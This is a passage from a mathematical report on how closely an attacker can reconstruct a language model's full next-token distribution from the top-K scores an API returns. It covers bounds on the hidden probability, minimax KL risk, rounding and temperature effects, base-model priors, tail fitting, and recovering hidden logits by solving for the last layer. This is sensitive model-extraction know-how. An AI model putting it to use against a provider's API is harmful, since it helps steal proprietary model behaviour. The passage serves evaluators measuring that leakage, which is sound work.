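| Worst-case TV error of the best guess | 0.772 | 0.04995 |

### Measurements on real models

Nie and colleagues calculated $U_K$ at 3,200 positions on their Qwen3-0.6B mathematics model.

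| K | Mean $U_K$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.124 |
| 20 | 0.908 | 0.237 |
| 50 | 0.858 | 0.288 |
| 100 | 0.809 | 0.317 |

Showing 100 tokens instead of 5 reduces the mean diameter by only 0.175. The number of hidden tokens hardly changes, so nearly all of the reduction must come from a smaller $\alpha_K$. For this vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, $U_K$ stays above one half until the last visible token has less than about 1/152,000 of the visible probability. At most positions, the hundredth token evidently still has a larger share than that.

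$U_K$ varies widely between positions. Its mean is 0.908 and its standard deviation is 0.237, and since it can't exceed 1, a minority of positions must have much lower values. These are probably positions where the model is almost certain of the next token, such as the second half of a common phrase, and the twentieth candidate is extremely unlikely. An evaluator should therefore report the spread of $U_K$ across positions as well as its mean.

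On Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with a vocabulary of 128,256, the value was 0.942 at K = 20. A smaller vocabulary by itself would lower $U_K$, so the higher value means that the twentieth token tended to have a larger share than in the Qwen model. Two small models are weak evidence about frontier models, but large diameters are probably common, because under the formula $U_K$ falls far only when $\alpha_K$ is tiny.

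### Why 0.908 doesn't mean that 91% of the probability is hidden

At K = 20, the Qwen model's actual hidden tail mass averaged only 0.176. $U_K$ is the mass the hidden tokens would have if each were as probable as the twentieth visible token.

Nie and colleagues state this distinction, but some of their wording obscures it. They write that about 81% of the diameter is unresolved at K = 100, but 0.809 is the mean diameter itself. They also write that the "vast majority" of the distribution is ambiguous at K = 20, which is true only if the attacker has only unnormalised scores and assumes nothing about language.

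Even a rough assumption changes the result a great deal. Zipf's law says that the frequencies of words in ordinary text are roughly proportional to 1/rank. If the hidden tokens in the worked response followed this pattern, starting from the twentieth token, their total probability would be about 0.08, which is close to the true 0.05 and far from 0.981. But we cannot tell from the scores whether the hidden tokens follow Zipf's law at this position, so the estimate is only as credible as the assumption. An attacker who knows a related model can make a better-founded assumption. Manski notes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that richer data can also ease the conflict between strong and credible conclusions, and an attacker may be able to get such data with further queries.

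The average of 0.176 may be unusually high. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) found that the top 20 tokens had between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 language models, which leaves a hidden tail mass of 0.003 to 0.05. Its texts were answers to questions, summaries and similar responses. The difference could come from the texts, the small size of the Qwen model or its narrow training. The published figures are not enough to separate these causes. For a normalised API, the hidden tail mass is the diameter, so the typical diameter could range from well under 0.01 to almost 0.2, depending on the model and text.

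### Rounding and noise

These calculations treat the returned scores as exact. If an API rounds log-probabilities to two decimal places, each one may be off by up to 0.005, which is about 0.5% of the probability. In the worked response, the visible total of 0.95 could then be anywhere from 0.945 to 0.955, so t is between 0.045 and 0.055, and the diameter rises to 0.055. Rounding matters more when the model is confident. If the true hidden tail mass is 0.001, the same rounding only narrows t to between 0 and about 0.006.

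Rounding has little effect on $U_K$ when the diameter is already large. Even if rounding shifts both the twentieth token's score and the visible total in the same unfavourable direction, $\alpha_K$ changes by about 1%, and the diameter in the worked response stays at about 0.98.

The scores also vary between identical requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces part of this variation to the limited precision of the numbers inside the model, since adding them in a different order can change the result. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured the variation on Qwen3-0.6B with two widely used serving programs. The relative standard deviation of a returned probability ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.019, depending on the program and how it grouped requests. At the upper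 end, a probability of 0.38 would typically be off by about 0.007, which is large compared with a hidden tail mass of 0.05. Averaging over repeated requests reduces this error.

The same variation can move tokens near the cut-off in and out of the visible list. When a token is missing from a list, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) assigns it the smallest log-probability in that list, since its true value can't be higher. The same limit defines the identified set, but the paper uses it as an estimate, which would be far too high for most hidden tokens.

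Some servers always return the log-probability of the token they sampled, even if it is not among the top K. In that case, the user sees one more token and can subtract its probability from t. The upper limit on each remaining hidden token's probability is still the probability of the K-th token, because the sampled token may be much less likely than others that remain hidden.

### Temperature and filters

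Temperature is a number T that divides all the logits before softmax. Chauvin and colleagues explain that log-probabilities conventionally describe the distribution at T = 1, so those from an API that follows this convention need no correction for temperature. But this is only a default, and some software lets the operator change it. According to the documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, an operator can choose to return logits or log-probabilities, either before or after temperature and other adjustments are applied.

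If the API returns logits after dividing them by a known T, the user multiplies them by T and calculates $U_K$ as before. If it returns log-probabilities at temperature T, multiplying them by T recovers the differences between the logits but not the log-probabilities at T = 1, because the sum in softmax's denominator is different. The user knows the hidden tail mass at temperature T but can only work out a range for it at temperature 1.

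That range can be wide. Suppose the hidden 0.05 in the worked response is split evenly among 100 tokens, at 0.0005 each, and the API returns log-probabilities at T = 0.5. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so the user learns the sum of the hidden tokens' squared probabilities. The same sum could come from 100 fairly likely tokens or from 99,980 very unlikely ones, so the hidden tail mass at temperature 1 could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.62.

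Filters can be even more misleading. Many services sample only from the most likely tokens, and vLLM can return log-probabilities calculated after it has removed the others. If the filter keeps exactly the 20 visible tokens, their probabilities add up to 1 and t appears to be zero. Zero is correct for the text the service produces, but the user knows only the proportions among the visible tokens in the model's own distribution, and the diameter in the worked response is again 0.981.

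### An unknown vocabulary size

The formula for $U_K$ includes the number of hidden tokens, which an outsider may not know exactly. Published vocabulary sizes can differ even for an open model. Price and colleagues give Qwen's as 151,643 tokens, while Nie and colleagues use 151,936. The larger figure probably includes special tokens and unused entries in the model's last layer. Choosing one figure over the other changes $U_K$ by at most about 0.0005.

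Larger mistakes about the vocabulary size also have little effect when the diameter is close to 1. In the worked response, $U_K$ would be 0.963 if the vocabulary were 50,000 instead of 100,000, and 0.991 if it were 200,000. When the diameter is small, it is almost proportional to the number of hidden tokens, so doubling the vocabulary nearly doubles it. An attacker who is unsure of the vocabulary size should use the largest plausible value, which gives an upper bound on the diameter. With normalised log-probabilities, the diameter in the worked response is 0.05 for any vocabulary of at least 220 tokens.

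## Bounding the KL error from below and above

With unnormalised scores, an attacker has to guess how much probability to reserve for the hidden tokens. In the worked response from the previous section, which shows 20 of 100,000 tokens, the right amount could be anything from 0 to 0.981. Reserving too much leaves the visible tokens with less than they should have, while reserving too little causes a large error if the hidden tokens turn out to be likely.

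The minimax KL risk is the smallest worst-case error that any guess q can guarantee over the identified set:

$$R_K^* = \min_q \; \max_p \; \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$$

The attacker chooses q first, and the error is then calculated for whichever p in the set makes it largest. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* calls this quantity minimax redundancy, a term from data compression for the extra length of a code designed without knowing which of several distributions will produce the data.

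Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, describe the smallest achievable worst-case KL error geometrically, as the radius of the smallest KL ball that covers the identified set. For TV, the radius is at least half the diameter, but this rule fails for KL, which is not a true distance. The set's KL diameter is infinite because one member gives the hidden tokens zero probability, yet its radius is finite. Polyanskiy and Wu also prove that the radius equals a channel capacity, which here is the most information a single sampled token could carry, on average, about which member of the set is the true distribution.

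### A lower bound from two candidates

Nie and colleagues get a lower bound by making the attacker's problem easier. They suppose the attacker knows that the true distribution is one of only two. In the first, the hidden tokens have zero probability. In the second, every hidden token ties with the K-th visible one, so the hidden tail mass is $U_K$, written U from here on. The smallest worst-case error any guess can achieve on these two is a lower bound on the worst-case error over the whole set of possible distributions.

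Suppose the guess reserves s for the hidden tokens, spreads it evenly and keeps the known proportions among the visible ones. Its error is

$$-\log(1-s)$$

if the first candidate is true, and

$$(1-U)\log\frac{1-U}{1-s} + U\log\frac{U}{s}$$

if the second is. Raising s increases the first error and, as long as s is below U, reduces the second. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal and collecting the terms in s gives

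$$\frac{s}{1-s} = A, \qquad A = U(1-U)^{(1-U)/U}$$

so the best reserve is s = A/(1 + A). The error at that point is the lower bound:

$$R_{\mathrm{bin}} = -\log(1-s) = \log(1+A)$$

In the worked response, U is 0.981 and A is 0.910. The attacker would reserve 0.476, and $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$ is 0.647 nats.

$R_{\mathrm{bin}}$ is at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, however little the API returns. The attacker can always guess the average of the two candidates, which gives every token at least half its true probability whichever candidate is true, so the log-loss rises by at most log 2 on any token. The formula gives the same bound, since A is at most 1.

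The capacity of the Z-channel, a standard model in information theory, is an independent check on $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$. A Z-channel always transmits a 0 correctly but turns a 1 into a 0 with probability p. *Jar Decoding* (2012) gives its capacity as $\log(1+(1-p)p^{p/(1-p)})$. The two candidates form a Z-channel whose input is the choice of candidate and whose output is whether the next token is hidden. The first candidate never produces a hidden token, and the second fails to produce one with probability 1 − U. Setting p = 1 − U in the capacity formula gives exactly $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$.

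Nie and colleagues report an $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$ of 0.538 nats at K = 20 and 0.437 at K = 100 for their Qwen3-0.6B mathematics model. These figures look similar and rather modest because $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$ cannot exceed 0.693. They are a poor guide to how large the risk is when U is close to 1.

### An upper bound for small U

An upper bound requires a specific guess and a limit on its error that holds for every distribution in the set. For their guess, Nie and colleagues reserve U/e (e ≈ 2.718) for the M hidden tokens and spread it evenly among them.

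No hidden token can be more likely than the K-th visible one. If the hidden tail mass is t, the K-th token has probability $(1-t)\alpha_K$, where $\alpha_K$ is its share of the visible probability. Since $M\alpha_K$ equals U/(1 − U), the limit on each hidden token is

$$p_u \le \frac{(1-t)\,U}{M(1-U)}$$

A guess that gives each hidden token s/M therefore underestimates it by a factor of at most (1 − t)U/((1 − U)s). Adding the error on the visible tokens gives a limit on the total error, which simplifies to

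$$E(t,s) = \log(1-t) - \log(1-s) + t\,a, \qquad a = \log\frac{U(1-s)}{(1-U)s}$$

With s = U/e, the largest value of E over all possible t is U/e + O(U²). For small U, the leading term of $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$ is also U/e, so the two bounds agree to first order and the risk is approximately U/e, or about 0.037 nats when U = 0.1.

This approximation fails for the values of U that APIs produce. At U = 0.908, the average for K = 20, U/e is 0.334 nats, which is less than the lower bound of 0.538. The function E is still a valid upper bound there, but it is more than twice $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$. Nie and colleagues do not determine the exact risk at large U.

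### The exact risk

The following calculation of the exact risk is original to this report. It shows that the function E is more than an upper bound, and it gives the best reserve.

An attacker minimizing worst-case error can give every hidden token the same probability, s/M. The API's response puts the same limit on every hidden token, so swapping the labels of hidden tokens leaves the identified set unchanged and does not change a guess's worst-case error. Averaging a guess over all possible swaps makes the hidden tokens equally probable. KL divergence is convex, as Polyanskiy and Wu prove, so the error of the averaged guess is never more than the average error of the swapped guesses. The averaged guess is therefore at least as good as the original. On the visible tokens, the best guess keeps the known proportions, because any others would increase the error whatever the true distribution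 is.

Next, we find the true distribution that gives the largest error for a given s. A hidden token with true probability $p_u$ adds $p_u \log(p_u M/s)$ to the error. Doubling $p_u$ more than doubles this term, so a given hidden tail mass produces the largest error when it is on as few tokens as possible. Each of these tokens then has the same probability as the K-th visible token, and the error is E(t, s).

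The worst value of t is where the derivative of E with respect to t is zero:

$$-\frac{1}{1-t} + a = 0, \qquad t = 1 - \frac{1}{a}$$

With t at this value, the derivative of the error with respect to s is (s − t)/(s(1 − s)). It is negative when s < t and positive when s > t, so the best reserve is s = t. By another result in Polyanskiy and Wu, the centre of the smallest ball is an average of the members farthest from it. Those members all have hidden tail mass t, so the centre does too, which agrees with s = t.

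Substituting s = t = 1 − 1/a into the definition of a gives

$$(a-1)\,e^{a-1} = \frac{U}{e(1-U)}$$

and the error itself simplifies to a − 1. The Lambert function W solves equations of this kind. Corless, Gonnet and colleagues (1993), in *On the Lambert W Function*, define it as the inverse of $we^w$, so W(x) is the number that satisfies W(x) exp(W(x)) = x. The minimax KL risk is therefore

$$R_K^* \approx W\!\left(\frac{U}{e(1-U)}\right)$$

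The result is approximate only because the worst-case true distribution may require a fractional number of tied tokens, such as 40.3. The last token then has less than the maximum probability, which lowers the risk by at most $\exp(\tau)/(eZ_A)$, or $\alpha_K/e$. Since the K-th token's share can't exceed 1/K, the reduction is at most 0.018 nats at K = 20 and usually far less.

In the worked response, U/(1 − U) is 52.6. Dividing by e gives 19.36, and W(19.36) is 2.18 nats, more than three times $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$. The best reserve is 2.18/3.18, or 0.686. In the worst case, about 4,150 of the 99,980 hidden tokens tie with the twentieth visible one, and the next token is hidden with probability 0.686. The guess spreads its reserve over 24 times as many tokens as actually tie, so the error is 0.686 × log 24, again 2.18 nats.

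$R_{\mathrm{bin}}$ doesn't account for this because its second candidate makes all the hidden tokens equally likely. Spreading probability evenly over them is then correct, and the attacker only has to estimate their total probability. If only some hidden tokens are likely, the attacker also doesn't know which ones.

Nie and colleagues tabulate both of their bounds for seven values of U. The exact risk should fall between them, and it does:

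| U | U/e | $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$ | Exact risk, before rounding | Upper bound from E with s = U/e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.110 | 0.123 | 0.137 | 0.142 |
| 0.50 | 0.184 | 0.223 | 0.278 | 0.294 |
| 0.70 | 0.258 | 0.349 | 0.514 | 0.559 |
| 0.81 | 0.298 | 0.437 | 0.745 | 0.825 |
| 0.91 | 0.335 | 0.541 | 1.163 | 1.309 |
| 0.98 | 0.361 | 0.644 | 2.134 | 2.416 |

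The exact risk is much closer to the upper bound than to the lower bound. The upper bound is too high only because the reserve U/e is too small. At U = 0.91, for example, U/e is 0.335, but the best reserve is 0.538.

Unlike $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$, the exact risk is unbounded and grows roughly with the logarithm of U/(1 − U). If an API with a vocabulary of 100,000 shows an unnormalised score for only the top token, the risk is between 8.0 and 8.4 nats.

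### The risk with normalised log-probabilities

With normalised log-probabilities, the attacker knows t, so the best guess reserves exactly that much and, by the same symmetry argument, gives each hidden token t/M. The worst truth puts t on as few tokens as the limit c allows, which is t/c tokens with probability c each. The guess is too low by a factor of Mc/t on all of them, so the risk is

$$t \log\frac{Mc}{t}$$

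If t/c is not a whole number, the true risk is lower by at most c/e. In the worked response, t is 0.05, c is 0.0005 and Mc/t is about 1,000, so the risk is 0.05 × 6.91, or 0.345 nats. This needs no correction because t/c is exactly 100.

| Worked response | Unnormalised scores | Normalised log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TV diameter | 0.981 | 0.05 |
| $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$, nats | 0.647 | Not applicable |
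| Minimax KL risk, nats | 2.18 | 0.345 |
| Best reserve for hidden tokens | 0.686 | 0.05 |

Normalised values reduce the KL risk only about sixfold, much less than they reduce the TV diameter, because they don't show which hidden tokens have the probability. That uncertainty adds at most t to the TV error, but it adds t times a logarithm to the KL error, and the logarithm is close to 7 here.

### What a guarantee costs in ordinary cases

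An attacker who minimises the worst-case error does worse on plausible distributions. Suppose that in the worked response the hidden tokens down to about rank 41 each have probability 0.0005, the same as the twentieth token, and that the probabilities of later tokens fall in proportion to $\text{rank}^{-1.5}$. The hidden tokens' probabilities add up to 0.05, and their shape is much closer to a real tail than the worst case is. The attacker sees unnormalised scores and spreads the reserve evenly.

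| Reserve | KL error for the realistic tail, nats | Worst-case KL error, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 4.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.90 |
| 0.686 | 1.16 | 2.18 |

Most attackers would sensibly choose something close to the second or third row. Reserving 0.20 instead of 0.05 raises the KL error by only 0.09 nats in the realistic case and lowers it by more than a nat in the worst case. Increasing the reserve further to 0.686 lowers the worst-case error by another 0.72 nats but raises the realistic-case error by 0.83.

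For normalised log-probabilities, the worst case is much more realistic. The attacker assigns the tail its correct total probability of 0.05, and the error is 0.24 nats for the realistic tail, compared with 0.345 nats in the worst case. Real tails are uneven enough that spreading this probability evenly over them also produces a large error.

An attacker can also estimate the tail from the visible scores. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, found that a model's logits, sorted from highest to lowest, fall almost linearly with the logarithm of their rank. They kept the top K logits of four open models, fitted a line to them and used it to fill in the lower ranks. Over 39,520 positions in ten books, the average KL error was 0.073 nats at K = 100, 0.048 at K = 200 and 0.027 at K = 500.

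These errors are about a tenth of the worst-case risk at similar K, but the comparison overstates what an attacker can recover. Narashiman and colleagues compare the sorted probabilities, as if the attacker knew which hidden token belonged at each rank, and they say that their method does not recover the identities of the tokens in the tail. The experiment does show that the hidden total is usually easy to estimate, because the average TV error at K = 100 was 0.072 and the average error in the total can't be larger than that. So an attacker with unnormalised scores can often do nearly as well as one with normalised log-probabilities, though without any guarantee. Either attacker would need another source, such as a related model, to identify the likely hidden tokens.

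### Choosing K for a tolerance

An evaluator may want to know how many tokens an API would have to show before an attacker could guarantee an error of at most δ nats. Nie and colleagues use their lower bound to answer this. No reconstruction can guarantee such an error if $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$ is greater than δ, so for δ = 0.1, U must be no more than about 0.25. For small tolerances, their rule of thumb is that U should be at most about eδ.

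These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the true risk is higher than $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$. The exact formula gives a condition that is both, apart from the small rounding term, and it no longer needs the Lambert function:

$$M\alpha_K \le \delta\, e^{1+\delta}$$

For δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.30, so U can be at most 0.23. With 100,000 hidden tokens, the K-th token must have no more than three millionths of the visible probability. The twentieth token in the worked response has about 175 times that limit.

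The required K depends on how fast the probabilities fall with rank. Narashiman and colleagues found that they fall roughly as $\text{rank}^{-\alpha}$ over the top 2,000 tokens, with an average α between 1.41 and 1.70 across ten open models with up to 3 billion parameters. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (Hu and Tang, 2026) fitted the same kind of curve to more than 100,000 distributions that Llama 3.1 produced on Wikipedia articles, and found exponents clustered around 1.8. The top five or so tokens don't follow the curve, and probabilities drop much faster beyond rank 100,000, but neither exception matters much here.

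The next table extends the worked response's tail as before, with hidden probabilities that stay level at first and then fall, for slopes between 1.41 and 1.8. In each case, the level stretch is just long enough for the hidden probabilities to sum to 0.05. The slopes serve only to predict what an API would show at a larger K. The attacker still assumes nothing about the hidden tokens.

| Tolerance δ, nats | Largest U allowed | K needed, unnormalised scores | K needed, normalised log-probabilities |
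|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | About 300 to 330 | 20 or fewer |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | About 920 to 1,350 | About 140 to 230 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | About 3,400 to 7,000 | About 1,400 to 4,900 |

OpenAI's current maximum of 20 is well below most of these values. For a tolerance of 0.01, the values of K for the two kinds of score are much closer together, especially if the tail is heavy. At that tolerance, the attacker's main problem is finding the likely hidden tokens, and knowing the total helps less.

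The required K also grows with the vocabulary. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000, gives an average of 3,247 tokens a probability above 0.00001, and that all tokens beyond rank 1,000 together have only 0.031% of the probability. The two figures can't both be right, because 2,247 tokens above 0.00001 would add up to more than 2.2%. Even so, if an API showed every token down to a probability of 0.00001, an attacker with unnormalised scores would face a risk of about 0.54 nats, whether that took 1,000 tokens or 3,000.

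All these values of K are for a typical position. Where the model is nearly certain of the next token, the twentieth candidate may have a probability below three millionths, and K = 20 is enough for a tolerance of 0.1. A provider can't keep the risk above a given level at every position by choosing a fixed K, because very little is hidden at the most predictable positions.

### Averaging over many positions

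Nie and colleagues prove that if the queries are fixed in advance and the positions share no structure, the minimax risk for the average KL error is the average of the minimax risks for the individual positions.

Any distribution that fits the response at one position can occur together with any that fits the response at another, so the worst case can occur at every position at once. The total error is a sum with one term per position, and the attacker's guess at one position affects only that term, so the best strategy is to solve each position separately. If one position has the worked response, with a risk of 2.18 nats, and another has U = 0.1, with a risk of 0.04 nats, the average risk is 1.11 nats. A thousand more queries, split equally between these two kinds, would not change the average.

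Evaluators should calculate the risk at each position before averaging. Both $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$ and the exact risk rise more and more steeply as U increases, so the risk at the average U is never higher than the average risk. The published $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$ values for the Qwen model match the formula applied to the mean of U, which gives a lower figure than averaging the risks at each position.

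| K | Mean U | $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$ at mean U, nats | Exact risk at mean U, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.652 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.626 | 1.86 |
| 20 | 0.908 | 0.538 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 0.858 | 0.484 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.809 | 0.437 | 0.74 |

The difference can be large. At K = 20, U had a mean of 0.908 and a standard deviation of 0.237. If 90% of positions had U = 0.99 and the other 10% had U = 0.17, the mean would be the same and the spread nearly the same, but the average $R_{\mathrm{bin}}$ would be 0.605 nats instead of 0.538, and the average exact risk would be 2.37 nats instead of 1.15. The real distribution of U is surely less extreme, so the true average for the Qwen model at K = 20 is probably between 1.15 and 2.4 nats. Finding it would require the value of U at each of the 3,200 positions.

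The averaging result does not cover an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the previous answers, or who appends sampled tokens to the prompt and queries again. It also does not account for the parameters that positions share, which let an attacker use one position to learn about another. A student trained on censored outputs can therefore have a lower average error than these bounds without contradicting them, especially if it starts from the same base model as the teacher.

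## Narrowing the possibilities with knowledge of the model

The bounds so far assume that the attacker knows only that no hidden token scores higher than the K-th visible one. Real attackers usually know more. They may know which open model the provider started from, how probabilities normally fall with rank, or the weights of the model's last layer. Each of these facts rules out some distributions in the identified set. But if the attacker is wrong about one of them, the smaller set may exclude the true distribution, and the attacker may not be able to tell from the response.

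### A known base model

Many companies build their models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new material. If the existing model has downloadable weights, an attacker can run it on the same prompt and read all its logits. Nie and colleagues call it the reference model and write $z_{\text{ref}}(u)$ for its logit for token u. They assume that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than a margin ρ. Each hidden logit then has two ceilings, and the lower one applies:

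$$z_u \le \min(\tau,\; z_{\text{ref}}(u) + \rho)$$

With ρ = 1, fine-tuning can multiply a token's exp(logit) by at most 2.7. The maximum is 7.4 with ρ = 2 and 148 with ρ = 5.

To find the largest possible hidden tail, the attacker adds up these separate ceilings instead of counting every hidden token at exp(τ):

$$C_R = \sum_{u \text{ hidden}} \exp\big(\min(\tau,\, z_{\text{ref}}(u)+\rho)\big), \qquad U_R = \frac{C_R}{Z_A + C_R}$$

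By the same proof as for $U_K$, $U_R$ is the TV diameter of the reduced set. It is never larger than $U_K$.

In the three-token example, the API returns logits of 2 for "mat" and 1 for "sofa". Suppose the base model's logit for "roof" is −0.5. With ρ = 1, the logit for "roof" can be at most 0.5 instead of 1, and its largest possible probability falls from 0.212 to 0.140. With ρ = 2, the limit on the logit would be 1.5, which is above τ, so the base model wouldn't narrow the range. If the base model's logit were −2 instead, ρ = 1 would limit the probability of "roof" to 0.035, and the attacker would wrongly rule out its true probability of 0.090.

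The comparison also requires both sets of logits to have the same offset. If an API adds a constant to every logit, it changes all the differences from the base model without changing any probability. An attacker can align the two sets using the visible tokens, but fine-tuning may have changed those tokens' logits too.

Nie and colleagues report that, for their Qwen3-0.6B mathematics model at K = 20, using the base model reduces the mean diameter from 0.908 to 0.492 for ρ = 1, 0.573 for ρ = 2 and 0.752 for ρ = 5.

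A base model reduces the KL error further, because it indicates which hidden tokens are likely. The attacker spreads the reserve in proportion to the ceiling on each hidden token's probability instead of evenly. The same factor then limits how far the guess can underestimate any hidden token, so the previous section's argument still applies. With unnormalised scores, the minimax KL risk is at most $W(U_R/(e(1-U_R)))$. With normalised log-probabilities, it is at most $t \log(C/t)$, where $C$ is the sum of the ceilings.

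The next table applies these formulas to the worked response with the realistic tail from the previous section. It assumes the most favourable case, in which the base model's logits match the true ones exactly but the attacker can't be sure of that.

| Margin ρ | TV diameter, unnormalised scores | KL risk at most, unnormalised scores, nats | KL risk at most, normalised log-probabilities, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
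| No base model | 0.981 | 2.18 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With normalised log-probabilities, the TV diameter stays at 0.05 even for ρ = 1. The ceilings on the hidden tokens' probabilities add up to about 0.107, which is just enough for two separate groups of tokens to have a total probability of 0.05 each. The KL risk still falls about ninefold, because those groups can no longer consist of tokens to which the base model gives extremely low probability.

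However, Nie and colleagues checked the assumption against the mathematics model's full logits and found that it fails badly. Even ρ = 5 was too small at 21% of positions. The largest shift at each position had a median of 4.25, so the assumptions behind 0.492 and 0.573 were false at half the positions or more. They conclude that $U_K$ is still the relevant bound for this model and that the method suits milder fine-tuning.

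These failures may matter less than they seem to. If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion by a factor of 1,000, it breaks the bound but is still negligible. The important quantity is how much probability lies above the ceilings, which the published figures don't include. An attacker can't run the check without the full logits. They can see how far fine-tuning moved the 20 visible tokens, but these are a small and unrepresentative sample of the 151,936-token vocabulary.

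### The shape of the tail

An attacker who doesn't know the base model can still use the regular way in which logits fall with rank. If $z_{(r)}$ is the r-th largest logit, the line that Narashiman and colleagues fit is

$$z_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha \log r$$

Here μ sets the height of the line and α its slope. Softmax turns logits on this line into probabilities proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. With α = 1.5, for example, the token at rank 2,000 is about 32 times less likely than the one at rank 200.

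The previous section gave the average KL errors from fitting this line to the K visible logits and using it to fill in the logits at every lower rank. The table adds the errors under two other measures.

| K | KL divergence, nats | Jensen–Shannon divergence, nats | TV distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.073 | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| 200 | 0.048 | 0.015 | 0.052 |
| 500 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.033 |

The errors differ somewhat between models. At K = 100, the KL divergence was 0.060 nats for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.085 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

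Even the smallest K in this test is five times OpenAI's maximum of 20. A fit to 20 tokens relies heavily on the first few, which often don't follow the line, and a small error in the slope changes the estimated tail considerably. In the worked response, the true hidden tail mass is 0.05. Extending the line from the twentieth token gives about 0.015 to 0.025 with a slope between 1.4 and 1.7, and about 0.08 with a slope of 1, as in the earlier estimate from Zipf's law.

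An attacker can't use a standard slope, because the slope varies from one position to the next. It tends to be steeper where the model is more certain, though its correlation with entropy is only −0.33. The straight line is not specific to language, since Narashiman and colleagues found that sorted random numbers from a normal distribution fit a line about as well. Training changes the slope, which rose from about 0.2 to about 1.6 in two models from Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints.

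A larger problem is that the line gives a probability for each rank but doesn't show which hidden token has that rank. Suppose an attacker knew the exact list of hidden probabilities in the worked response but not which tokens they belong to. Any assignment of the list to the 99,980 hidden tokens would fit the response, so by the symmetry argument of the previous section, the best guess is still to give all of them the same probability. The error of this guess is 0.24 nats for the realistic tail, whichever assignment is true. Without the list, the minimax risk is 2.18 nats for unnormalised scores and 0.345 nats for normalised log-probabilities. Knowing the list therefore helps greatly when the hidden tokens' total probability is unknown, but only modestly when the API already reveals it.

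An attacker could take the missing order from a base model, sorting the hidden tokens by its logits and assigning them the fitted probabilities in that order. This method uses only the base model's ranking, so a general change in confidence should affect it less than it affects the margin ρ. The method would still misplace the tokens that fine-tuning affected most.

### The last layer as a system of equations

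Knowledge of the model's last layer can reveal both the hidden probabilities and the tokens they belong to. Just before that layer, the model has condensed the text so far into a vector h of d numbers, where d is the hidden width. The last layer is a matrix W with one row of d numbers for each token. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the corresponding number in h and adds up the products:

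$$z = Wh, \qquad z_u = w_u \cdot h$$

All V logits therefore depend on only d numbers. Every list of logits the model can produce is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so these lists form a d-dimensional subspace of the V-dimensional space of all lists. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck. Finlayson and colleagues prove that the same restriction applies to the probabilities, because softmax is linear under a suitable definition of adding and scaling distributions.

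Take a model with d = 2 and five tokens. The attacker knows W but not h, which is (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W | True logit | Probability | Score from the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.656 | 5 |
| sofa | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.241 | 4 |
| bed | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.089 | 3 |
| roof | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.012 | Hidden |
| car | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.002 | Hidden |

The API has added 2 to every logit, and the attacker doesn't know this. The constant cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from another:

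- "Mat" scores 1 more than "sofa". Their rows differ by (0, 1), so the second number in h is 1.
- "Mat" scores 2 more than "bed". Their rows differ by (1, 0), so the first number in h is 2.

The attacker now knows h and can multiply it by the last two rows of W to get scores of −1 for "roof" and −3 for "car". Applying softmax to all five scores gives the exact probabilities, so the three unnormalised scores were enough to determine the whole distribution, including the total hidden probability.

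In general, K scores give K − 1 differences, and h has d unknown numbers. The attacker therefore needs at least d + 1 scores, and d of the differences must be independent. If the API had shown "mat", "bed" and "roof", the rows would have differed by (1, 0) and (2, 0). Both differences give only the first number in h, so the second would have remained unknown.

Anyone with a model's full weights can run it, so these equations are useful when the attacker knows only the last layer. Carlini and colleagues extracted that layer from two older OpenAI models. An attacker can also learn the subspace from complete outputs, and the next section covers what that requires.

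The last layer of a known base model may be a poor substitute for that of a fine-tuned version. Finlayson and colleagues explain that the subspace stays the same if fine-tuning doesn't change the last layer, but changes if the developer retrains the whole model. They found that outputs from one Pythia checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of neighbouring checkpoints.

### The threshold on real models

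In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested the d + 1 threshold on seven open models. At 64 positions per model, they kept the top K scores, solved for h and rebuilt the full distribution. The next table shows the smallest K at which the median KL error fell below one millionth of a nat.

| Model | Hidden width d | Smallest K with error below $10^{-6}$ nats | d + 1 as a multiple of 20 |
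|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 2,049 | 102 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,560 | 2,561 | 128 |
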